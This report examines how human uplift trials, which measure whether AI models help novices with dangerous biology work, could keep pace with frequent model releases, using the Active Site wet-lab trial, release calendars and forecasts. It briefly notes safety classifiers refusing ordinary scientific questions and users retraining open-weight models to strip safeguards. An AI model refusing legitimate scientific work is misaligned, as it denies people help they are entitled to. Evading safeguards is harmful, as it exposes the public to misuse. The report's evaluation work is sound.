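# Running human uplift trials fast enough to keep pace with AI model releases

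## What an uplift trial measures, and why new models arrive faster

A human uplift trial is a randomized experiment that measures how access to an AI model changes people's performance on a task. Researchers have run such trials in software engineering, law, customer service, education and biology. The trials that matter most in AI policy concern misuse, such as whether a chatbot could help someone with no training in biology carry out dangerous laboratory work that they could not manage with a search engine. Developers and governments want to know this before a model reaches the public, because the answer affects whether to release it and which requests it should refuse. But a careful trial takes months, and the leading developers release new models every few weeks.

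### A small invented example

Suppose researchers want to know whether an AI model helps beginners build a radio. They recruit 200 people who have never soldered anything, and a computer randomly assigns each person to one of two groups, called arms. Everyone gets the same parts, eight hours and access to internet search, but only one arm may also use the AI model. The other is the control arm. Afterward, an examiner who does not know which arm each radio came from switches it on and notes whether it picks up a station. That yes-or-no result is the endpoint, the outcome the trial measures.

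Random assignment matters because people differ. If participants could choose, the technically minded might all ask for the AI model, and researchers couldn't separate their talent from the model's help. Random assignment tends to spread talent, patience and prior knowledge evenly over both arms, including traits nobody thought to measure.

Suppose 30 of the 100 people with the model build a working radio, against 20 of the 100 in the control arm. The uplift is 10 percentage points as a difference, or 1.5 as a ratio. Both are worth looking at, because three successes against two would also give a ratio of 1.5 but a difference of only one percentage point. Uplift can also be negative. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calls the term a misnomer because some trials have found no improvement from AI access.

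This result is not enough to conclude that the model helps with radios, because with 100 people per arm, luck alone can change the gap considerably. The usual 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to +22 percentage points, so the result is consistent with anything from a slight hindrance to a doubling of the success rate. Statistical power is the probability that a trial detects an effect of a stated size if the effect exists. If the model raises success from 20% to 30%, a trial of this size has roughly 37% power at the conventional significance threshold. Reaching 80% power, a common target, would require nearly 300 people per arm. If the model doubles success from 20% to 40%, a little over 80 people per arm would give the same power. A team that saves time by recruiting fewer people will therefore mostly detect large effects and miss moderate ones.

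The meaning of an uplift result also depends on what the control arm can use. A gain of ten points over internet search is a different finding from the same gain over a textbook. Paskov and colleagues found wide variation, with some research teams restricting the control arm to basic search or tools without AI and others letting it consult human experts. The choice gets harder as AI features spread through everyday software, since a control participant's "ordinary" tools may already include some AI.

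### What a test of the model alone leaves out

Most tests of AI models involve no human participants. A developer scores the model on a benchmark, a set of questions with known answers, and can do the same with the next model. While models scored below experts on biology benchmarks, developers could cite that as a reason to think the biological risk was low. A February 2026 post by METR, a nonprofit that studies the capabilities and risks of AI models, describes how this argument stopped working. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, and models now beat experts on most biology benchmarks.

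A high benchmark score does not establish that a model is dangerous in a beginner's hands. According to *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), which reports a laboratory trial by the research group Active Site, benchmarks leave open whether novices can get expert-level help from a large language model (LLM, the kind of AI behind chatbots) and whether they can apply that help over a long, complicated task. Laboratory work also depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn through hands-on practice and rarely write down.

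*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) provides direct evidence that the two kinds of test can give different results. It reports a trial in which novices had up to 13 hours to work on computer-based biology problems, one arm with several AI models and the other with only the internet. The novices with AI did substantially better than the control arm and beat expert baselines on several benchmarks. Yet the models working alone often outscored the novices who used them. The participants' answers didn't reflect everything the models could do, so a developer who had only the models' own scores would have overestimated how well these novices performed with AI.

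An uplift trial therefore measures the combined effect of what the model can do and how well a particular group of people can use it. That is closer to the question about misuse, but it introduces a bias of its own. The METR post, whose author helped run the Active Site trial, warns that a trial may understate uplift outside the trial, because participants can be slow to learn how to use a model well and third parties may need months to build useful tools around it. One practitioner whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed complained that people conflate how well users do with today's AI and how well they would do after a few years of practice. The second is often what matters for a release decision.

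Demand for this evidence comes partly from law. Paskov and colleagues point to the EU AI Act, which mandates evaluations of the most advanced models, and to New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53, which require public reporting of safety evaluations. Developers have also published frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, that tie their precautions to evaluation results. These rules concern evaluations in general. The case for human trials in particular is that most existing evaluations compare AI systems with one another, so the effect on users is largely unmeasured.

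The METR post separates when to start building safeguards from when they must work reliably. One such safeguard is a classifier that detects and blocks requests related to biological weapons. Recent classifiers probably took teams of engineers months to develop, so a developer who waits for a trial to show substantial uplift before starting work on safeguards will be late even if the trial is quick.

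### How fast the models come

According to the METR post, AI companies typically have "days or few weeks" between finalizing a model's training and planning its deployment. In a rigorous trial, the participants' work alone can take many weeks. Four new frontier models came out while the Active Site trial was running in the summer of 2025.

Those four were part of a longer pattern. In July 2026, Jaeho Lee of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, looked at how long each leading model had stayed in front on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index combines results from over 50 benchmarks into one score. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023. From February 2024 to June 2026 the lead changed 17 times, with a median lead of about seven weeks and a longest lead of 98 days.

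The seven-week figure somewhat overstates how often the top model changes, because Epoch AI counts any rise in the top score as a change, even when the gap is well within the margin of error. Under a stricter rule, several leads would last moderately longer. But the count also leaves out every new model that did not take first place, and a model can matter for misuse without leading an index of general capability.

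Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, Sonnet 4.6 on 17 February, Opus 4.7 on 16 April, Opus 4.8 on 28 May and Fable 5 on 9 June, according to Epoch AI's data. Sonnet 5 followed on 30 June (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5*, 2026). The gaps between these six releases were 12, 58, 42, 12 and 21 days. Anthropic then released Fable 5.1 in September (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, 2026) and Fable 5.2 on 9 November (*Announcements*).

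If a team had been ready to start an eight-week trial of Opus 4.7 on the day it came out, the last participant would have finished on 11 June, two weeks after the release of Opus 4.8 and two days after that of Fable 5. The team would still have had to analyse the results. Fable 5 scores higher than Opus 4.7 on Epoch AI's index (161.0 against 156.3), though the confidence ranges overlap.

Not every release needs its own trial. Anthropic describes Sonnet 5 as close to Opus 4.8 in performance but much weaker than its current Opus models at cybersecurity tasks, so a developer worried about cyberattacks could reasonably skip a trial of it. Releases can also differ in ways a capability score does not capture. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different levels of safeguards, and only Fable is generally available. A trial of one would not show how much help people get from the other.

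A trial result keeps some of its value after a newer model is released, but how much depends on what the trial found. If novices gained a lot from the older model, they would probably gain at least as much from its more capable successor, unless the developer had tightened the safeguards in between. A finding of little or no uplift is much weaker evidence about the successor, but it is the finding a developer would most like to carry forward to the next release.

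### What people who run these trials report

The fullest account of the problem from the inside is an interview study by Paskov and colleagues, a team led from the research institute RAND. RAND first published it in March 2026 as *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (RCT stands for randomized controlled trial), in a working paper series whose papers may not have been formally peer reviewed. A revised version followed in May.

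The team interviewed 16 people in July and August 2025, all of whom had run or were running at least one uplift study with LLMs. To find them, the team searched Google Scholar for trials from January 2023 to June 2025 and identified ten suitable studies among 106 articles. They wrote to the researchers behind those ten, to people at major AI developers whose published model reports mentioned uplift studies, and to researchers behind further studies that two senior team members knew of. They also asked each interviewee to name one or two others (snowball sampling). They contacted 53 people in all, and just under a third took part.

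The interviews covered 16 studies. Six were mainly about biology, and seven looked in some way at worst-case misuse. All but one were randomized trials with at least two arms. Their sizes ranged from under 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. In the radio example, a trial with 110 people would have about 23% power to detect a true rise from 20% to 30%. Scoring people on many items instead of a single yes or no can increase power, but the median study was still too small to detect small effects reliably.

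Paskov and colleagues describe a tension between speed and rigour. Realistic studies of long tasks may take months or years from design to completion. In that time the model can change, sometimes without notice to the researchers, and so can the question that decision-makers want answered. One interviewee observed that even the same participants, tested again six months later, would perform differently simply because they had become more used to LLMs.

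Repeating a trial with a newer model is also hard. Another interviewee said it is awkward when reviewers ask for results on a different model, and pointed out that a trial is not "a static benchmark that you can just re-run." The researchers would have to recruit new participants, which is often unrealistic. This may be the most useful remark in the interviews for anyone who wants faster trials, because it suggests that much of the effort goes into people and organization and comparatively little into the model.

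Fast trials can still be rigorous. In a brief laboratory task, the model has little time to change, and researchers can more easily keep the control arm from using AI. Paskov and colleagues note that short, tightly controlled studies may isolate the model's effect better than long ones. But such studies may be less representative of how people use AI in practice.

The sample has obvious gaps. Fourteen of the 16 interviewees worked at institutions in the United States, ten had worked on only one uplift study, and just one came from an AI company, despite repeated approaches to others. Companies face the tightest deadlines, so the study has the least evidence from the people who have to fit a trial in before a launch. The paper also recommends basing policy on several studies with different designs rather than on any single trial, fast or slow.

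### Turnaround time and the proposals for cutting it

Keeping pace with model releases means shortening the turnaround time, which is the time from getting access to a model to having a result that can inform a decision. Teams can do this without shortening the whole project by finishing some work, such as designing tasks or recruiting people, before they get the model.

This may be why the METR post is more optimistic than the interview study. Its author thinks teams have learned enough about running these trials to shorten their timelines without sacrificing rigour. That seems plausible for preparation, but less so for the weeks in which participants do the task, because cutting that time usually changes what the trial measures.

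Most of the measures on offer are proposals or borrowings from medicine, with little record so far in uplift trials:

- Researchers could run trials on a regular schedule, for example twice a year, with a permanent team that does not have to start afresh for each model.
- They could set shorter tasks or recruit fewer participants, at some cost in realism or statistical power.
- They could keep a standing panel, a pool of people whom they have recruited and screened in advance, and who have already given consent.
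- They could write a reusable protocol, a trial plan that an ethics board (the committee that must approve research on people) approves once, and in which they can then replace the model under test without a full new review.
- They could begin with a pre-release checkpoint, a saved version of the model that exists before the public release and may differ from the released one.
- They could run a rolling trial, which keeps enrolling participants and adds new models as arms while it runs.

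## Where the months go in a laboratory trial

How much time each of these measures could save depends on where the time goes now. The nonprofit Active Site ran the best-documented example, a wet-lab trial (one in which participants do physical laboratory work), in the summer of 2025. A team of four spent more than a year on it, and participants worked in the laboratory for eight weeks of that time.

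### How the trial worked

The team tested whether AI models help novices with the laboratory skills involved in building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants used low-risk materials in five separate tasks that, even combined, would not yield a dangerous product. They first practised measuring tiny volumes of liquid. The next three tasks, which were the core of the trial, were growing human cells, joining pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. In the fifth, participants measured the amount of RNA in a sample.

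The 153 participants came from the Boston area, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and about four in five studied a science or engineering subject. Between 26 June and 22 August 2025, the laboratory offered each participant 39 four-hour sessions, and participants attended 37 on average.

For each task, participants got an objective but no instructions. They had to find a suitable procedure themselves and pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. Staff gave them safety training but no technical help.

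All participants took a four-hour course in using LLMs before the team randomly assigned 77 people to the AI arm and 76 to the control arm. The control arm could use search engines, video sites, online textbooks and scientific databases, and read discussion forums without posting. The team blocked email, messaging and AI tools, including the AI summaries in search results. The AI arm had the same resources plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and could switch between them freely.

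The models ran without safety classifiers, so participants might have received more help than they would have with the classifiers on.

The team took several precautions against bias. It pre-registered the trial, publicly recording the main comparison before participants began so that it could not pick a more flattering one afterward. An independent statistician ran the random draw. Two couriers who knew the assignments collected the participants' samples but did not score them. The team mixed samples from both arms before assessment, so the scientists who scored them did not know which arm each came from. The participants knew their own arm because they could tell whether they were using a chatbot.

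### What the trial found

The main endpoint was success at all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people in the AI arm (5.2%) and five of the 76 in the control arm (6.6%) achieved it. The team had chosen to test only whether the AI arm did better (a one-sided test), and the P value was 0.759. If AI access made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about three times in four.

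Only nine of the 153 participants succeeded, too few to show much about whether AI helped. The uplift ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with anything from a large reduction in the success rate to more than a doubling. The team had expected many more people to finish, because its pilot work suggested success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it.

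Outside forecasters were too optimistic as well. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of predicting events), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* gives the forecasts as 12% without AI and 27% with it. Because so few participants finished, the trial had only about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success.

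Results on the individual tasks were slightly more favourable to AI. The AI arm had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant across all participants. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without (P = 0.059). In joining DNA, the AI arm did slightly worse, at 16% against 18%.

Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the success rates for growing cells were 80% and 63%, a difference that is significant on its own (P = 0.025). This result deserves some caution because it leaves out people who dropped out or missed too many sessions, and because the team tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of tests.

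The team also divided the four tasks after the warm-up into 22 steps. At 21 of them, a larger share of the AI arm than of the control arm got that far. These results are weaker evidence than 21 independent ones would be, because the same people count at every step and anyone who reaches a late step has usually passed the earlier ones. The team's analysis of the furthest step each person reached is a better summary. It gave a probability between 81% and 96%, depending on the task, that AI access helped.

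Finally, the team combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI access multiplies the success rate at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval (the range to which the model assigns 95% probability) from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is most likely, but no benefit is still plausible, and a tripling is unlikely. The team chose this analysis after the trial because completion rates were low, so it carries less weight than a pre-registered analysis would. However, it uses far more of the data than an analysis of only the nine people who finished everything.

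The trial measured the effect of having models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all available, so a developer cannot use these figures to work out how much its own model contributed. OpenAI's models produced about 42% of the text that participants generated with AI, Google's 33% and Anthropic's 26%.

The participants' behaviour also complicates the result. They sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% of the AI arm never uploaded an image, even though the models could examine photographs of their work. People who used the models more did not do noticeably better at growing cells. Both arms named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, and those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

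### What the transcripts added, 14 months later

The trial did not establish why so many people in the AI arm failed. They might have understood what to do but lacked the manual skill, or the models might have given them bad advice. A more capable model would fix bad advice much more easily than a lack of manual skill, so the reason for the failures affects how far the result applies to later models.

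Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) looked into this in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, with colleagues at the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and at RAND. They read the participants' conversations with the models and reconstructed what each person had done. They began with a part of the DNA task that people can do entirely on a computer, which is working out which pieces to join and how.

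By the original count, 60 people in the AI arm requested materials for this task. Of these, 56 requested the right ones, but only 12 of those succeeded. This looked like strong evidence that manual skill was the obstacle, since 44 people seemed to have the right materials and still failed.

The laboratory notebooks showed that many of the 56 had requested the right pieces of DNA only as part of a larger set. In their last attempt, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination, and another four used the right pieces with the wrong method. That left 29 people whose plan could have worked. If 12 of those 29 succeeded, the success rate at the manual stage was about 41%, compared with 21% under the original count.

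This attributes some of the failures to the models' advice rather than the participants' manual skill, but how many is uncertain. The 29 who chose correctly may have been more careful or more able than the others, and Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know whether the others would have failed at the manual stage anyway. The figures cover only the AI arm, so they help explain its failures but don't give a new estimate of uplift. The original paper had already noted that the models often gave wrong answers in this task, but it had not shown how many people then used the wrong materials.

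More importantly for later models, the mid-2025 models made several consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. The older models also coped much worse with badly written prompts, which matters a great deal for novices. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that a new trial could find greater uplift. That is a reasonable expectation, but it is based on the quality of the models' advice, and another trial would have to test whether novices with a 2026 model succeed more often in the laboratory.

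The analysis appeared on 6 November 2026, more than 14 months after the last laboratory session and almost nine months after the paper. METR had already listed how to go through hundreds of pages and notice where a model gave wrong advice among the unsolved problems of these trials. A developer deciding in late 2025 whether the trial's result applied to its next model would have wanted the analysis then.

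### The calendar

The dates are precise from the first laboratory session onward:

- **26 June 2025:** participants began work, with models that were current at the time.
- **7 August:** the AI arm got access to GPT-5, on the 28th of 39 study days.
- **18 August:** it got access to Claude Opus 4.1, on the 35th study day.
- **22 August:** the last session took place.
- **18 February 2026:** the paper came out as a preprint, 180 days after the last session and one day after Anthropic released Sonnet 4.6.

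The time before June 2025 is harder to reconstruct because METR lists the work (designing and piloting the tasks, obtaining ethics approval, recruiting participants) without dating each part. It says the whole effort took four people more than a year. The preparation therefore took more than four months if that year ran until the paper came out, or more than ten months if it ended with the last session.

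Some of this work was slow because the team was doing it for the first time. On the second day of the trial, the team loosened the requirement for moving on from the warm-up because too few people were meeting it. After the last session, but before learning which results came from which arm, it lowered the standard for successful virus production to what its own staff could achieve with the quantities supplied. A second trial with the same tasks could start with both corrections.

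Researchers running a second trial would also have realistic success rates to plan with. The first team had to rely on pilots that turned out to be far too optimistic, and the paper suggests that future researchers may need larger pilots or a longer period in the laboratory. Larger pilots would take more time but are needed only when the tasks are new, while a longer laboratory period would add time to every repetition.

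The paper came out six months after the last session, but a developer could act on preliminary results long before publication. The pre-registered comparison needs only four numbers, and a computer can calculate it at once. In this trial, however, that comparison was the least informative result. Clearer estimates came from combining tasks and tracing each person's progress, and the team worked out part of that approach only after the trial. The team has since published its analysis code, so others repeating the same tasks could get those estimates much sooner.

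The trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. Grants came from the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body founded by leading AI developers), Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. METR compares this with the estimated costs of two well-known biology benchmarks, $0.4 million and $2.9 million, and argues that such trials are held back by a shortage of people who can organize them rather than a shortage of money. The comparison slightly favors the trial because a benchmark is cheap to rerun, though METR replies that models now beat most benchmarks within months.

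### Which steps a new model would repeat

A team running a laboratory trial designs the tasks once. It recruits and trains people for each new group of participants, and it has to arrange access and analyse the results for each new model.

The table sorts the main steps this way. The last column is a best case for a future trial of the same form. It assumes that the team has finished everything it can before it gets the model, participants are ready to start, and all equipment works. No trial has yet shown that these figures are achievable. The few days for setting up the model and the one to two weeks for analysis are rough assumptions.

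| Step | How often | Time in the Active Site trial | Time left once the model is available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing and piloting tasks | Once | Part of at least four months of preparation | None |
| Ethics and biosafety approval | Once, if reviewers allow reuse | Part of the same preparation | None |
| Equipping the laboratory and writing analysis code | Once | No separate figure | None |
| Recruiting and training participants | Each group | Part of the same preparation | None |
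| Laboratory work | Each group | Eight weeks | Eight weeks |
| Setting up access to the model | Each model | No separate figure | A few days |
| Analysing the results | Each model | Up to six months, including writing the paper | One to two weeks for the main results |

Preparation would cut the turnaround time from many months to roughly nine or ten weeks. Most of that reduction comes from steps that a team needs to do only once. But the laboratory work alone takes longer than the few weeks, at most, that developers usually have before a release, so even a well-prepared trial of this form cannot finish in time. This is partly why METR proposes running such trials about twice a year, alongside quicker tests of each model.

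The table counts laboratory work as time needed for each group of participants, but a new model usually needs a new group. The 2025 participants had up to 156 hours of practice by the end, so they could no longer serve as novices in a trial of the next model. As METR says, it is straightforward to let participants already in a trial use another model. Participants in the AI arm got two new models this way, but they had GPT-5 for only the last 12 sessions and Claude Opus 4.1 for only the last five, after learning a good deal with older models. Because everyone in the AI arm had access to every model, the trial could not separate the effect of the new ones.

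The results suggest that just stopping the trial before eight weeks would lose many of the successes. Growing cells was by far the most achievable of the core tasks, yet it took 31 days after the task opened for half of the AI arm to succeed, and 45 days for half of the control arm. If the trial had ended after four weeks, fewer than half of the people in either arm would have completed even that task, and the main endpoint would have had even fewer successes to count.

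Longer days might help more. Participants worked half-days, so their 39 sessions added up to only about 20 full days of work. Eight-hour sessions would fit the same 156 hours into four weeks. But the laboratory already ran separate morning and afternoon shifts, so the team would have needed more space or fewer participants. Longer days also wouldn't make cells grow faster. Even without these problems, a four-week trial would leave almost no time to analyse the results and act on them before a release.

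## How often to test, and who would run the trials

Even a well-prepared laboratory trial of the kind Active Site ran would give its main results nine or ten weeks after the team got the model. A good schedule can't remove that delay, but it can limit how much it matters. A team could run a trial for every release, run trials at fixed intervals, or enrol participants continuously and give each new group the latest model.

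### Three schedules compared

A trial for every release is the only schedule that can inform the decision to launch a particular model, because its evidence concerns that exact model. However, the developer has to delay the launch until the results arrive. If the developer launches sooner, the trial can still inform a later decision to tighten the safeguards. Testing each of Anthropic's six releases from February to June 2026 in a trial as large as the one in 2025 would have taken 918 novices, and most of the trials would have overlapped.

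Trials at fixed intervals suit decisions that are not tied to a model's release, such as whether the safeguards on models already in use are strong enough, or whether a developer should start building stronger ones. The evidence may be several months old when someone needs it, but one permanent team can run the trials, and it knows a year ahead when it will need participants and laboratory space.

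Continuous enrolment can give early warning, but only of very large uplift. A new model can enter the trial within days, and the first people to use it finish eight weeks later. Detecting smaller uplift takes longer, because continuous enrolment does not add participants. Suppose a laboratory takes in 306 people a year, enough for two trials of the 2025 size, and spreads them evenly. About six people start each week, and three of them use AI. A new model then needs about six months to reach the 77 users that the AI arm had in 2025, plus eight weeks for the last of them to finish. The laboratory would also have to stay open and staffed all year.

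### METR's proposal for two trials a year

The February 2026 post by METR proposes in-depth trials at fixed intervals, "perhaps twice annually and more over time," with several models tested together in each. Its author sympathises with the view that a trial for every release is infeasible. Developers would still run benchmarks on every release, and the trials would help show how far to trust those benchmarks. A footnote adds the option of running trials continuously during a period when decision-makers need constant evidence. The post does not work out sample sizes or dates.

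A trial could test several models together in two ways. Participants could choose freely among all the models, as they did in 2025. METR points out that this is cheap, and the combined result would be useful to a government, though less so to a single developer. Alternatively, each model could have its own arm, which would give developers separate results but require about 77 more participants for each extra model. Four models and a shared control arm would take about 385 participants, two and a half times as many as in 2025.

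The plan also depends on benchmarks being a reasonable guide to uplift between trials. Researchers need to know how much uplift corresponds to a given score, and the 2025 trial is the only laboratory trial of its size that could provide an estimate. Two trials a year would add four more comparisons in two years, each with a wide margin of error, while researchers kept replacing the benchmarks.

Newer tests may be better suited to the job. On 6 November 2026, OpenAI introduced BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 routine laboratory tasks in which an AI agent has to interpret raw experimental data. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* explains that everyday laboratory work involves failed experiments and ambiguous images, which benchmarks built from published figures may miss. An AI helping a novice would have to interpret the same kind of material. But the benchmark tests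 agents, not people, and its stated purpose is to help scientists. A trial would be needed to find out whether agents that score higher also give novices more uplift.

*Active Site*, a project page at MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers, describes a simulated version of the laboratory study. A person or an AI agent would choose an experimental step and get an outcome based on what happened to real participants who did something similar. Active Site could then run the simulation on each new model within days. Another suggested project would use data from past studies to estimate how participants would have done with a different model, then check those estimates against real results that the researchers had set aside. Both are ideas for fellows to work on, and both need data from repeated human trials.

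### How old the evidence would be

Suppose trials run twice a year, with enrolment ending on 1 January and 1 July and results arriving eight weeks later, on 26 February and 26 August. Everyone uses the newest models available on the day enrolment ends, so the age of the evidence is counted from that day.

If launches fall evenly through the year, the average age of the evidence at launch is the turnaround time plus half the interval between trials. With an eight-week turnaround and a trial every six months, the evidence is eight weeks old for a model launched on the day results come out, about 34 weeks old for one launched just before the next results, and 21 weeks old on average.

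The table applies this invented schedule to the real release dates of five Anthropic models in 2026. The last column assumes that each model enters the first trial after its launch.

| Model and release date | Newest completed trial | Age of the evidence at launch | Wait for a result on the model itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, 5 February | July 2025 | 31 weeks | 29 weeks |
| Opus 4.7, 16 April | January 2026 | 15 weeks | 19 weeks |
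| Opus 4.8, 28 May | January 2026 | 21 weeks | 13 weeks |
| Fable 5, 9 June | January 2026 | 23 weeks | 11 weeks |
| Fable 5.2, 9 November | July 2026 | 19 weeks | 16 weeks |

Opus 4.6 is the worst case because it was released three weeks before the January trial reported. Its developer would have had to rely on results from people who used the models available in July 2025. By the time results for Opus 4.6 came out, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 would all have been available for months.

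A trial like Active Site's would need nine or ten weeks, which would raise most of these figures by one or two weeks.

Running trials more often would help more than speeding up each one. Running a trial every three months instead of every six, with the same eight-week turnaround, lowers the average age from 21 weeks to 14.5. Keeping the six-month interval and halving the turnaround to four weeks lowers it only to 17. But the more frequent trials need twice as many participants, and a four-week turnaround would require a different kind of task.

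It is unclear whether evidence that is 21 weeks old is good enough. Leading models have recently held the top spot on Epoch AI's index for a median of about seven weeks, and at that rate the lead would change about three times in 21 weeks. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models gave better advice than earlier models, which suggests that a year is too long to rely on a reassuring result. Nobody has comparable evidence for a gap of five months.

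### Decisions that a developer can reverse

METR's proposal applies only where developers can reverse their release decisions, at least to a meaningful degree. If a company launches a model and a later trial finds substantial uplift, the company can still tighten the safeguards. METR thinks a few months of elevated risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. The argument also fails if the stakes between trials are intolerably high or the next trial is too far off.

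People use a closed model through the developer's own service, so every request passes through the company's computers and tightening the safeguards is technically simple. This stops future help, but someone who obtained a working plan in March still has it in August, so the developer may not be able to undo the harm.

METR's argument is also partly circular. It depends on misuse being unlikely during the months before a trial, yet one purpose of the trial is to find out how much help a misuser would get. A developer can partly avoid this by using other evidence, such as the previous trial and the model's benchmark scores. That seems reasonable when the new model is only slightly better than one already tested in a trial, but it is much less convincing after a large jump in capability, when the developer would most want a trial.

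Open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run, do not meet the condition. The developer cannot recall the copies, and users can retrain a model to remove its safeguards. A developer would therefore need the evidence before releasing the files. On the six-month schedule above, it would have to wait eight to 34 weeks, which few companies would accept voluntarily.

A regular series of trials could still help with open-weight models. The most capable closed models have often been ahead of open-weight ones, so a trial may already have tested a closed model of similar ability by the time an open-weight developer is ready to release. The 2025 trial ran without safety classifiers, so it matches an open-weight model more closely than a trial with classifiers would. However, the comparison would rest on benchmark scores, and two models with the same score might not help a beginner equally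 well.

The condition also makes little sense unless the stronger safeguards already exist. A model launched just after enrolment for a trial ends would not have its own result for about 34 weeks. If the developer then needs four months to build a classifier, novices will have had the model without adequate protection for almost a year. A developer with a tested classifier ready could switch it on within days of the result.

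METR advises companies to build safeguards early and to think beforehand about which results should trigger them. Early deployment lets a company test a safeguard under pressure and use customer feedback to reduce false positives, where a model refuses an ordinary scientific question. But biologists have to put up with those refusals before anyone has shown that the safeguard is necessary. METR suspects the investment will be worthwhile anyway, although it gives no figures for the cost.

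### What developers and laws require

Anthropic's Risk Reports are the closest thing to a fixed interval in a developer's current policy. Version 3.0 of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, committed it to publishing one every three to six months, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4*, which took effect on 8 July 2026, keeps the reports and has sections on their timing and on external review.

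Two trials a year would fit this schedule well. A company that published every six months could include a new trial in each report, while one that published every three months would have to use each trial in two reports. The schedule gives companies a regular opportunity to use evidence from human trials, but they can publish on time without running a new one.

The laws mostly tie developers' duties to model releases. California's SB 53, as signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they deploy a new frontier model. They must also review their safety framework at least once a year. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, they must send the state a summary of their risk assessments for models they use internally. The EU AI Act requires developers to evaluate general-purpose models that pose systemic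 risk, but the article that creates this duty doesn't specify how often. Neither law requires trials with human participants.

A series of trials would be voluntary for now, because a company could comply with SB 53 by summarizing benchmark results, which it can get within days.

### Agreeing in advance on what a result would mean

Arguments over what a result means can cause further delay. Active Site tried to limit this by asking the Forecasting Research Institute to survey people before the 2025 results came out. Parry and colleagues collected predictions of the results, along with estimates of the risk of a human-caused disease outbreak, accidental or deliberate, that would kill at least 100,000 people or cause at least $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate of that risk for 2028 was 0.3%.

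Three months later, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again, now knowing the results. Thirty left their estimate of outbreak risk unchanged, 26 lowered it and nine raised it. The median estimate among the 65 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

Respondents estimated outbreak risk under hypothetical results from a 2026 repeat of the trial, with newer models but the same design, tasks and sample size. Their median estimate rose from 0.3% to 0.7% if 25% of the AI arm and 5% of the control arm succeeded at all three core tasks, and to 1.3% if half of the participants succeeded.

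With estimates like these on record, a government or developer could start from an agreed interpretation on the day a trial's results come out. A trial of the 2025 size would have roughly 95% power to detect a gap between 5% and 25%. The survey only recorded beliefs and didn't commit anyone to act on them, but a company could go further and commit to switching on a stricter classifier, for instance, if the AI arm's success rate passed a certain level.

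These estimates also imply roughly how much risk METR would tolerate between trials. If the annual risk of a large outbreak rises from 0.3% to 0.7%, the added risk over 34 weeks is about 0.26 percentage points, or roughly one chance in 400. This assumes that all of the increase comes from access to AI and that the risk is spread evenly over the year. The forecasts are also guesses about a very rare event. Still, a one-in-400 chance of an event that could kill 100,000 people is not obviously negligible.

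The survey has other limits. Its hypothetical results concern success at all three core tasks, which was the least informative measure in 2025. People would still have to work out how to interpret a trial that found a large effect on one task and none on the others. Respondents' estimates moved closer together in the second round, but they had seen one another's forecasts as well as the results, so the evidence alone doesn't explain the agreement.

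The median superforecaster's predictions were also much closer to the actual results than the median virologist's. The superforecaster predicted success rates of 8% without AI and 16% with it, while the virologist predicted 30% and 40%. The groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant, but these results give little reason to think that knowing virology helps people predict how beginners will do.

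After seeing the 2025 results, respondents expected 7% of the AI arm to succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, rising to 11% by 2030. Rodriguez and colleagues think greater uplift is possible. Repeating the trial would show which view is more accurate.

### People, money and institutions

METR's claim that skilled operations staff are scarcer than money comes from someone who helped run a trial, in a post that also advertises jobs at Active Site, so it needs some independent support. Interviews by Paskov and colleagues provide a little. Later interviewees often suggested contacts who were already on the list, and one interviewee said that "the AI uplift world, it's still kind of small."

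In an undated job advert, *Chief of Staff*, Active Site seeks its first chief of staff, whose job would include running recruitment and screening for its studies and building "repeatable systems so each study runs more smoothly than the last." A permanent team could keep such systems from one trial to the next, whereas much of the experience is lost when a team assembled for a single trial breaks up.

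Some capacity exists elsewhere. The contractor Signature Science (2026) says it designs laboratory tests of biological and chemical uplift, but it does not indicate how many trials it could run or how quickly.

Money is less of an obstacle, but repeating a trial is still expensive. For its autumn 2026 study, Active Site offers participants $26.25 an hour and a bonus of $230 to $2,400. Wages for the 40 half-day sessions come to $4,200 per person. Paying each new group of 153 novices at these rates would cost between about $0.7 million and $1 million, a third to a half of the $1.9 million that the whole 2025 trial cost.

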